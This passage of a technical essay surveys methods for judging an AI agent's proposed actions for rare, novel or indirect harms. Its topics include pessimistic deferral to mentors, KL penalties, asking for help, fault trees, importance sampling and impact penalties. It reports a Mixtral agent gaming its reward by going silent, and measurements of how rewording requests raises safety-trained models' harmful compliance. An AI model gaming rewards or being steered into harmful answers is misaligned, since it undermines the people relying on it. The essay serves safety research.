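The guarantee holds only if the agent's models include both the true world and the twin, and the rewards the agent actually receives stay above zero. Including the twin limits how much computation it can take to check whether $E$ has happened. The mentor can still cause the event, so the protection depends on how cautious the mentor is. Cohen and Hutter admit that the agent is tractable only when its class of world models is very simple. A class rich enough to describe a university's computer system would be far too complex.

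Cohen and Hutter prove that their pessimistic agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads pays twice as much. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

### Almost every action breaks some precedent

The guarantee covers each event separately, because an agent that avoided every unprecedented event could hardly do anything. Deleting old logs is routine, but deleting these logs today is unprecedented. That event also has a twin world, in which rewards stop as soon as it happens. A date is easy to describe, probably easier than the failure in Kyoto, so a $\beta$ high enough to guard against that failure might also stop the agent from deleting any logs today.

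Far-fetched dangers like these cancel out when a judge averages over world models, as in Ord and colleagues' example of the dropped pencil, but not when it evaluates each action by its worst case. If one plausible model predicts that deleting the logs ends all reward and another predicts the same for leaving them alone, both options have a worst-case value of zero and the agent has to defer.

Cohen and Hutter prove that deferrals eventually die out but cannot say how soon, because they know of no finite performance bounds for such general environments. They also cite an experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. A practical system would probably need a rule for which kinds of novelty matter, and choosing that rule requires some of the foresight that pessimism was meant to replace.

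### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Developers commonly discourage strange behaviour with a KL penalty on moving too far from the original model. This penalty can fail to make unfamiliarity count against an action, because the original model only predicts what people would do, and in a new situation it can't rule much out. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that after an unprecedented event that is simple to describe, an idealised agent can switch to a nearly reward-maximising plan with little KL divergence. The bound on the divergence doesn't depend on how much human behaviour the original model was trained on. They also prove that simple unprecedented events keep occurring, and compare them to the new road conditions that self-driving cars keep meeting.

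Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, with a fixed KL allowance for the whole conversation. Because an empty reply counted as neutral, the agent learned that it could do well by saying nothing. It fell almost completely silent with an allowance of 20, and did so less reliably with 10. An allowance of 10 is enough to make a behaviour certain if the original model gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded lessons has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. The experiment produced only a bad teacher, and it did not test whether plans that maximise reward are simple, which the theory also requires.

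Their alternative gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.9 to an administrator deleting the logs and 0.1 to compressing them, while another assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest values are 0.2 for deletion and 0.1 for compression. These add up to 0.3, so the agent asks for help the rest of the time, with probability 0.7. When the models agree, the values add up to 1 and the agent never asks.

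Nobody has a practical version of this method. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where catastrophe is possible, because it might miss a relevant possibility.

### Learning by asking instead of trying

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every kind of action and see what works. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that this makes sense only if the learner can recover from every mistake. An untried action could have excellent or disastrous results, and the learner has no safe way to find out which if it can learn only by trying the action.

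The usual guarantee is that the average loss per round goes to zero. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 mistakes in a million meets this standard, because its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. That is no comfort if any one of the mistakes could erase all the data. Plaut and colleagues instead measure the chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

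where $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance that action $y_t$ is safe in situation $x_t$, provided that nothing has gone wrong before. If each of 10,000 actions is 99.99% safe, the chance of getting through them all is only 37%.

In their model, the learner can ask a mentor at any step, and the only feedback it gets is the action the mentor would take in that situation. The learner never finds out how close it came to disaster, just as an administrator whose script ran without trouble doesn't learn whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million.

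Asking a mentor for help isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a learner that asks about a shrinking share of situations becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action. The learner can't use an answer from one region to work out the correct action in another, so it has to guess in every region where it hasn't asked.

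The positive result therefore needs two further conditions. The mentor's way of choosing has to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. And advice has to carry over between similar situations, a condition that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, they require

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

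Using advice from situation $x'$ in situation $x$ changes the chance of safety by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

The algorithm follows an ordinary learning method but checks each action the method proposes. It looks for the situation nearest to the current one in which the learner asked for help and the mentor chose the same action. If that situation is too far away, the learner asks for help again. The ordinary method keeps mistakes infrequent, and the check limits the danger of each one. As the number of rounds grows, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help goes to zero.

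The 2024 paper left open whether such a learner could also do its job well when some actions are irreversible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it can in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They compare the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so reward lost through an irreversible mistake counts against the learner even if it acts as well as possible afterwards. As the number of steps grows, the learner's average shortfall per step and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero.

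That rate can fall extremely slowly. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the guarantee allows the number of questions in $T$ steps to grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

Ignoring constant factors, a learner taking 10,000 steps would ask about 1,000 questions if one number described its situation, about 6,600 if it took ten numbers and about 9,600 if it took a hundred. Describing a real server would take far more than a hundred. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, although starting from existing records could greatly reduce the number of questions. The learner must also observe the whole situation, know the class of possible mentor policies and measure distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

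### A familiar command in a changed situation

Suppose the agent on the server has deleted old logs 200 times with an administrator's approval. It now proposes the same command while someone is overwriting the script that contains it. If the learner's description of the situation records that the script is changing as it runs, the nearest precedent may be different enough to make the learner ask first. With only the text of the command to compare, the learner matches it to yesterday's identical command and goes ahead.

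Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped between these sizes, a measure of distance based on size would wrongly treat the two spots as alike, and a better measure would place them far apart. The learner doesn't have to construct that measure itself, but it must be told which cases are close. There is no obvious reason why a detector of unfamiliar cases that has never encountered the jump would separate the two spots. Assuming local generalization therefore means assuming that the learner won't mistake unfamiliar cases for familiar ones.

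Pessimism looks better in theory, because the idealised agent has a twin world for every event in its class, including the overwriting of a running script. In practice, a developer might approximate it by asking a language model for ten different accounts of what the command could do and basing the decision on the worst. If none of the ten mentions an empty variable, the worst may be a missing login record. The method would help with a disaster that the model rates as unlikely, but only if one of the accounts includes it.

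### What the mentor would do and what a reviewer would approve

In both lines of research, the agent is judged against its mentor, so a mentor with the same blind spot won't correct it. A human reviewer at Kyoto or Buncefield might have failed in the same way.

In the mathematical results, though, the mentor chooses the action, while a person checking an agent's work usually approves or rejects what the agent proposes. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if we could trust the mentor never to carry it out. An administrator asked what to do about a full disk might add storage or run a command they have used for years. The same administrator might approve a reasonable-looking script from an agent. To get the protection that the theorems describe, a developer would have to let the human act, which takes longer than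 approving a proposal.

The choice of mentor also depends on which failure people fear. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) notes that flying needs a pilot as mentor and surgery needs a surgeon, though neither has to be near optimal. When nobody has identified the danger, it isn't clear whom to ask. At Buncefield, an expert on fuel tanks might have been less useful than someone who had studied vapour explosions.

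### 500 reviews a day

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and the judge defers the 5% that look least familiar. Reviewing those 500 actions at five minutes each takes about 42 hours a day, which is more than five people's full-time work.

Whether this pays depends on how much harm is in the deferred actions and how much of it the reviewers catch. Let $D$ be the daily expected harm from actions that the company would otherwise allow, $s$ the share of it that lies in the deferred actions, $r$ the share of that harm that reviewers prevent and $C$ the cost of reviewing. Deferral pays if

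$$r\,s\,D>C.$$

Now suppose that one action in a million causes a disaster, which uses up either 10,000 or 100,000 working hours. For each size of disaster, the table shows what share of the harm in the deferred cases reviewers must prevent to break even.

| Share of harm in the deferred 5% | Disaster costs 10,000 hours | Disaster costs 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Impossible | 83% |
| 50% | 83% | 8% |
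| 80% | 52% | 5% |

The first row shows what the company would get by deferring actions at random. The result is even worse if dangerous actions look more ordinary than harmless ones. The last column shows that reviewers who miss most of the dangerous cases can still be worth using if a disaster is severe enough. Deferral is therefore easiest to justify for the severe harms in the blind-spot argument, provided the judge defers many of the actions that would cause them.

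Reviewers may struggle to catch half of the dangerous cases. If the deferred actions contain 80% of the harm, reviewers would see a dangerous one about once every 125 days, among 62,500 others. A reviewer who approved everything would be right more than 99.99% of the time and might not discover the problem for months. Reviewers can also be too strict. If they wrongly block 1% of the harmless cases and each mistake wastes an hour, the required catch rate in the 80% row rises from 52% to 58% for the smaller disaster.

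The company could save time by applying one answer to a whole group of similar actions, roughly as Plaut and colleagues' algorithm does. If 400 of the 500 reviews concern the same kind of log deletion, one decision might cover them. But the group might include the one deletion that runs while its script is changing.

### When waiting is the dangerous choice

In both mathematical models, the mentor answers at once, but a real administrator may be asleep when the disk fills. If the server stores hospital records, waiting until morning could keep doctors from seeing a patient's allergies overnight.

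A judge that scores only the proposed action leaves out the harm of waiting. Suppose the deletion has an expected harm of 1, while waiting for a reviewer carries a 10% chance of an outage with a harm of 50. Waiting then has an expected harm of 5, so it is the worse choice even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. The judge could avoid this error by simulating the delay as it would any other action. Developers can also give the agent a reversible option to use until someone answers, such as moving the logs to spare storage.

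Such an option is harder to find when the whole situation is new. In an outbreak of an unknown disease, using an untested treatment and letting the disease spread are both unprecedented. A rule that counts only the novelty of actions would favour doing nothing, which could be the most harmful option. If an AI system advising a health ministry defers, the decision goes to officials who have no precedent for it either.

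## Searching for severe outcomes on purpose

An ordinary rollout starts with the action and follows whatever is likely to happen next, so it rarely reaches an unlikely disaster. Developers can instead tell the judge to start from a disaster and work out how the action might contribute to it. They can also sample bad outcomes much more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards, or have the judge score general warning signs, such as the action being impossible to undo, without predicting how harm would come about.

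### Working backward with a fault tree

Safety engineers have long reasoned backward from disasters. A fault tree puts an unwanted event at the top, lists what could cause it directly, and then lists what could cause each of those causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough by themselves, and an AND gate joins conditions that must all hold. One branch of a tree for the loss at Kyoto University might look like this:

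1. The top event is that a maintenance script deletes users' files.
2. This happens if the script contains a delete command AND the command's path variable is empty AND the script has permission to delete in the users' storage.
3. The variable is empty if someone forgot to set it OR misspelled its name OR replaced the script while it was running.

With this tree, the judge has to decide whether an update makes any part of the tree more likely, rather than predict what the update will lead to. The most likely result of the Kyoto update was no harm, but the tree would have pointed the judge to the timing of the replacement.

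The tree can also protect against causes nobody listed. If the script stops whenever the variable is empty, all three causes in the example become harmless, and so does any other cause that would leave the variable empty. The judge could therefore request this check without predicting the mistake.

Working backward can take as much computation as working forward. If every event has five possible causes, a tree eight levels deep has 390,625 events at the bottom, as many as a forward search with five successors per event. Combining the two takes much less. Searching four levels forward from the action and four levels back from the disaster gives 625 events each, and the judge looks for an event that appears in both sets. Developers can also build the backward half once and reuse it for every action. But matching is hard when one search produces "the variable has no value" and the other produces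 "the path points to the root folder".

Engineers combine both directions in a bow-tie diagram. A critical event, such as a tank losing its contents, sits in the middle. A fault tree on the left traces its causes, and an event tree on the right follows its possible consequences. Analysts then mark the barriers that could stop each path.

### Adding past accidents to the diagram

A diagram doesn't help with a scenario that analysts leave out as too unlikely. *Towards a new approach for the identification of atypical accident scenarios* gives three reasons why safety reports omitted accidents like Toulouse and Buncefield. People paid little attention to such risks, didn't know about earlier accidents and warnings, and used methods that didn't identify the scenarios. One response was to draw bow-tie diagrams that include every cause and consequence of a leak, however unlikely.

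Paltrinieri, Tugnoli and colleagues (2013), in *DyPASI Methodology*, added a search of the accident record. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Analysts draw a conventional bow-tie for the site.
2. They search accident databases and research papers for accidents, near misses and studies involving similar substances, equipment or sites.
3. They rank the results by relevance and by severity, on a five-step scale from near miss to disaster.
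4. They turn the important cases into chains of causes and consequences and add these to the bow-tie.
5. They add barriers, and mark which ones worked in past accidents, which ones failed and which ones are new.

For a warehouse of ammonium nitrate like the one at Toulouse, the procedure added branches that conventional diagrams lacked. Some began with mundane mistakes, such as ordering or delivering the wrong product. For petrol tanks at an oil depot, the search produced this ranking:

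| Type of event | Records found | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Vapour cloud explosion | 10 | Disaster |
| Natural events | 6 | Disaster |
| Malicious interference | 6 | Accident |
| Fire, tank fire or explosion | 30 | Incident |
| Rupture, leak, spill or overfilling | 27 | Mishap |

A ranking by frequency would have put vapour cloud explosions third. But the severity ranking classes overfilling as a mishap, even though the Buncefield explosion began with an overfilled tank. A judge that scored a faulty level switch by looking up "overfilling" would still get the wrong answer unless the diagram connected overfilling to the explosion.

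The history of a site can matter as much as the history of its equipment. In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami destroyed the storage facility of the Sendai refinery in Japan. An earthquake had already damaged the facility's tanks in 1978, and Paltrinieri and colleagues note that the area's historical records contained at least two earlier cases of an earthquake with a tsunami.

In these examples, the researchers already knew which accidents they wanted the method to find. Still, the search terms in the Buncefield case included "oil depot", "tank" and "gasoline", which an analyst could easily have chosen before the explosion.

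### What a language model could add

Keyword searches work when the old accident and the new situation are described in the same words. A search for "supercomputer" and "backup" would miss a report about an installer that erased someone's home computer, though that report might be a useful precedent for the Kyoto case. A language model could instead search for the mechanism, which is a delete command with an empty variable.

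Language models can also propose scenarios. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, gave small models an outcome, such as a declared emergency, and asked for a combination of causes and a story connecting them. They drew on voluntary reports that pilots, controllers and other aviation workers had sent to NASA. In one version, a search algorithm chooses the causes and the language model writes only the story. The algorithm prefers combinations with a high plausibility score,

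$$\pi=\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{\delta_k}{\binom{p}{k}},$$

where $p$ is the number of causes in the scenario and $\delta_k$ is the number of groups of $k$ causes that have occurred together with the outcome at least once.

For a scenario with three causes, the maximum score is 3. If every cause has a precedent, and so do two of the three pairs, but nobody has reported all three causes together, the score is $1+\tfrac23+0\approx1.67$. A combination counts the same whether it occurred once or a thousand times, so the score doesn't penalise rarity. It does penalise novelty, since the score can't exceed 1 if one of the three causes has never occurred with this outcome.

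Mascia and colleagues state that by "novel" they mean a new combination of known factors. They measured a scenario's realism by how closely it resembled a real report they had held back, but acknowledge that a scenario with no close match could still be realistic. By this measure, the language model's combinations of causes were more realistic than random ones but not significantly different from those of the search algorithms. None of the ten outcomes tested was a crash, so the results provide little evidence about severe accidents.

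All backward methods need someone to name the disaster first. Asking several models instead of one may not produce a much broader list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) had models from four companies list the possible losses from systems such as automatic emergency braking. The models listed different numbers of losses but agreed on the substance. This agreement could mean that the lists covered everything important, or that the models all missed the same losses.

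A backward search can also turn up unlikely harms. A model asked to explain how an action could cause a disaster will probably find some path to one, just as models in the car wash experiments overreacted when prompted to imagine that something was unavailable. The judge still has to estimate how likely the model's path is.

### Importance sampling

The earlier example of a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a harm of 10,000 shows how deliberate sampling can help. With 100 ordinary rollouts, the judge had about a 1% chance of simulating the catastrophe even once. In importance sampling, the developer changes the world model so that the catastrophe is common, then gives each rollout a weight that corrects for the change. The estimated probability is

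$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability of rollout $x_i$ under the original world model, $q(x_i)$ is its probability under the changed model, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the rollout contains the catastrophe and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the changed model makes every catastrophic rollout 5,000 times as likely, so that half of all its rollouts end in catastrophe. Each of these counts for only 1/5,000. If 50 of 100 rollouts contain the catastrophe, the estimate is

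$$\frac{50}{100}\times\frac1{5{,}000}=\frac1{10{,}000}.$$

The typical error is about 10% of the true probability, and ordinary sampling would need about a million rollouts to match that accuracy. The judge would now predict an expected harm close to 1, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so it would reliably block the action.

This works well because the changed model raises the probability of all the catastrophic rollouts by the same factor. Suppose instead there are two routes to the catastrophe, each with probability 1 in 20,000. The developer thinks only of the empty variable and raises the probability of that route to one half, while that of the other route falls to 1 in a million. Most sets of 100 rollouts will then contain only the first route, and the judge will estimate about half the true risk. In about one set in 10,000, the neglected route will appear with a weight of 50 and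 push the estimate above 50%. The method is still right on average, but a developer who runs it once will almost certainly get an answer that looks precise and is too low.

### Measuring rare outputs of language models

In 2026, several groups used these methods to find out how often language models produce rare outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most probable answer, it complied with 1.6% of 313 requests. After 10,000 samples per request, it had complied at least once with 74% of them.

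To use fewer samples, Angell and colleagues created an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal representations. They mixed this version with the original to keep the importance weights stable. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

Rewording a question can also greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1-in-8-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 paraphrases, the estimate was 28%. If simulated consequences are as sensitive to wording, a developer could learn very little about an action from a precise probability for one description of it.

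In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the model's weights to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty that keeps the training from concentrating on a few easy examples. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for training. The events, such as a particular word or word fragment appearing in the text, were much simpler than disasters. The tests also used small models, because checking such estimates takes a great deal of sampling.

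The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2 after training, 95% of estimates for the rarest events fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. That is impressive for a 1-in-a-billion event, but a 16-fold underestimate would turn an expected harm of 1 into about 0.06, which could lead a judge to approve the action.

Training needs a signal that guides the model towards the event before it has produced any examples. Yang and colleagues suggest using a condition that is necessary for the event. If the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command, the signal could reward delete commands with or without the permissions. A fault tree supplies such conditions, since everything directly under an AND gate has to happen for the event above it to happen. A signal that is too broad wastes some samples, but one that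 leaves out a route to the event can keep that route out of the samples, and you can't tell from the weights of the other samples that it is missing.

### Splitting promising simulations

Splitting leaves the world model unchanged and spends more effort on simulations that seem to be heading for disaster. Suppose four things must go wrong in turn, and each has a 1-in-10 chance once the previous ones have happened. The developer starts 100 rollouts, and in about ten of them the first thing goes wrong. The developer makes ten copies of each of these, runs the copies through the next stage, and repeats this for the remaining stages. Multiplying the share of rollouts that go wrong at each stage gives an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000. This method produces about ten disasters from 400 partial rollouts, while ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 full rollouts to produce that many.

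The method needs a way to tell which partial rollouts are promising. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested this on a small story-writing model, using an opening with about a 1-in-80,000 chance of a toxic continuation. When they used a toxicity score to choose which unfinished stories to copy, the method was only 0.38 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, perhaps because the beginning of a story that later turns toxic can look like any other. The best version in their main comparison used the model's internal representations for the early stages and the toxicity score for the later ones, and was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

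This is a particular problem for indirect harms. A rollout in which someone renames a variable looks no closer to disaster than any other, so splitting may discard it before any harm develops. Internal representations might contain an early signal of danger, as they did for toxic stories, but we can't assume they do for a chain of events that wasn't in the model's training data.

Splitting has an advantage when developers later widen their definition of harm. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the existing samples. Angell and colleagues' method then underestimated the new probability by 58%, because it had concentrated on the old definition. Three versions of splitting that used internal representations were off by about 1% to 2%. A developer who finds a new kind of harm in old simulations could therefore estimate its probability without starting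 again.

### An accurate estimate of the world model's mistake

These studies aim to measure how likely a model is to produce an output, which enough ordinary sampling would also show. When a developer applies the same methods to simulated consequences, the result is the probability that the world model assigns to a disaster, which may be far from the disaster's true probability.

Suppose an action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a harm of 100,000, but the world model gives it a 1-in-a-billion chance. Even perfect importance sampling would only recover the world model's 1 in a billion, so the judge would predict an expected harm of 0.0001 instead of 100. If the world model gives the harm no probability at all, its weight is zero however often the changed model simulates it. A language model normally gives every sequence of words some probability, but many sampling settings remove the least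 likely words. Even without those settings, the difference between zero and $10^{-30}$ hardly matters for a decision about the action.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes a related problem within a model. Its splitting method samples from a simplified distribution of the model's internal states, so its estimates are only as reliable as that simplification. World models are also simplifications, usually much cruder ones.

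The program that recognises disasters in the rollouts can add errors. If it wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless rollouts as catastrophic, it raises the estimate for a 1-in-10,000 catastrophe to about 11 in 10,000, and running more rollouts would not correct this.

The weights are harder to control in long simulations because a rollout's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If the changed model gives each of a route's eight steps a third of its original probability, a rollout along that route counts 6,561 times as much as it would in ordinary sampling. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses such products to evaluate robots. One robot's controller failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would have needed about 280,000 runs to collect 100 failures. Robot developers can compare the simulation with physical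 trials, but there is no such test for a judge that assesses a bank's announcement.

Deliberate sampling can still be useful when its probabilities are wrong. Each catastrophic rollout describes a possible failure, and a human or another model can check whether it is realistic. A developer who reads that a script might lose its variable halfway through a run can investigate without believing the estimated probability of 1 in a billion.

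### Warning signs that need no known path

Some features of an action suggest that a mistake would do serious harm, whatever the mistake is. The action may be impossible to undo. It may affect many people or machines at once, or its effects may spread to places the agent doesn't control. It may also remove the means to notice and correct mistakes, such as backups, logs or a human's ability to stop the agent. Yang and colleagues give four examples of catastrophic agent failures, each with at least one of these features: deleting a production database, leaking sensitive data, making an irreversible financial transaction and seeking power.

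AI safety researchers have turned similar ideas into impact penalties, which lower an agent's reward when it changes the world more than its task requires. A penalty called relative reachability counts the situations that an action puts out of reach. Attainable utility preservation instead measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. A simple version is

$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|,$$

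where $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could still achieve goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing.

For the agent on the full server, the values might be as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Goal | Do nothing | Delete logs | Compress logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find last month's logins | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Restore a user's files | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Run a large new program | 2 | 8 | 6 |
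| Penalty | 0 | 5.3 | 1.7 |

Deletion gets the larger penalty even though nobody predicted that a security team or an auditor would need the logs. The penalty also counts gains in what the agent can do, because a large gain may give it power that people didn't intend it to have. In this example, the extra disk space is the purpose of the task, but it still accounts for more than a third of the penalty for deletion and most of the penalty for compression.

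Researchers have tested impact penalties mostly in small simulated worlds, where a program can calculate what remains possible. A consequence judge would have to predict what remains possible, so the penalty can miss the same harms the judge fails to foresee. If the judge expects the Kyoto update to leave the users' files untouched, the predicted penalty is close to zero, even if that expectation is wrong.

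A judge might do better to score what an action could affect instead of what it probably will affect. The Kyoto script contained a delete command and had enough access to erase 34 million files. A judge could work this out from the command and the permissions, without simulating events. The score would be crude, since it would have been just as high on the days when the script ran safely.

### Ordinary actions share the same signs

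Nobody can unsend an email. A security update may change every computer in a company within an hour, and a vaccination campaign is both large and irreversible. Suppose one action in a million is disastrous, and a warning sign is present in 90% of disastrous actions and 5% of harmless ones. An action with the sign then has a disaster probability of about

$$\frac{0.9\times10^{-6}}{0.05}=18\times10^{-6}.$$

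This is 18 times the average, but about 55,000 of these actions are still harmless for every disastrous one. If the judge requires several signs, and these are present in 60% of disastrous actions and 0.5% of harmless ones, the ratio falls to about 8,000 to 1. However, 40% of disastrous actions then trigger no warning.

Blocking every action with a warning sign would therefore stop a great deal of useful work. A small precaution, such as making a backup before each deletion or trying an update on ten computers first, is easier to justify. If a disaster would waste 10,000 working hours, then under the first of the two rules, a precaution that always works is worth taking if it adds no more than about 11 minutes per action.

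Impact penalties also depend on the baseline used for comparison. If the baseline is doing nothing, the penalty applies to an agent that prevents a flood, because that changes what would have happened, but not to one that lets the flood happen. A harm that builds up through thousands of small, reversible steps may also show no strong sign at any single step.

### Rare, novel and indirect harms

The methods fail on different kinds of harm:

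| Method | Rare harms | Novel harms | Indirect harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward analysis | Strong, if nobody filters by probability | Finds new combinations, but needs a named disaster | Strong, if the judge knows every link |
| Deliberate sampling | Strong, if the world model's probability is about right | Weak, because the world model may give them almost no probability | Harder as chains get longer |
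| Warning signs | Works at any probability, with many false alarms | Best of the three, if the action shows a sign | Weak, if the signs appear only in later steps |

A developer could use warning signs to decide which actions need a backward search, because building a fault tree for every email would take far too much work. In the Kyoto script, the warning sign would be the broad permission to delete. The developer would then look for ways the command could reach the users' files, and might find that an empty variable would let it. Sampling could estimate how often this happens, but that estimate would be the least reliable part of the analysis. The developer may not need it, since a check for an empty variable takes one line of code and is worth adding whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.
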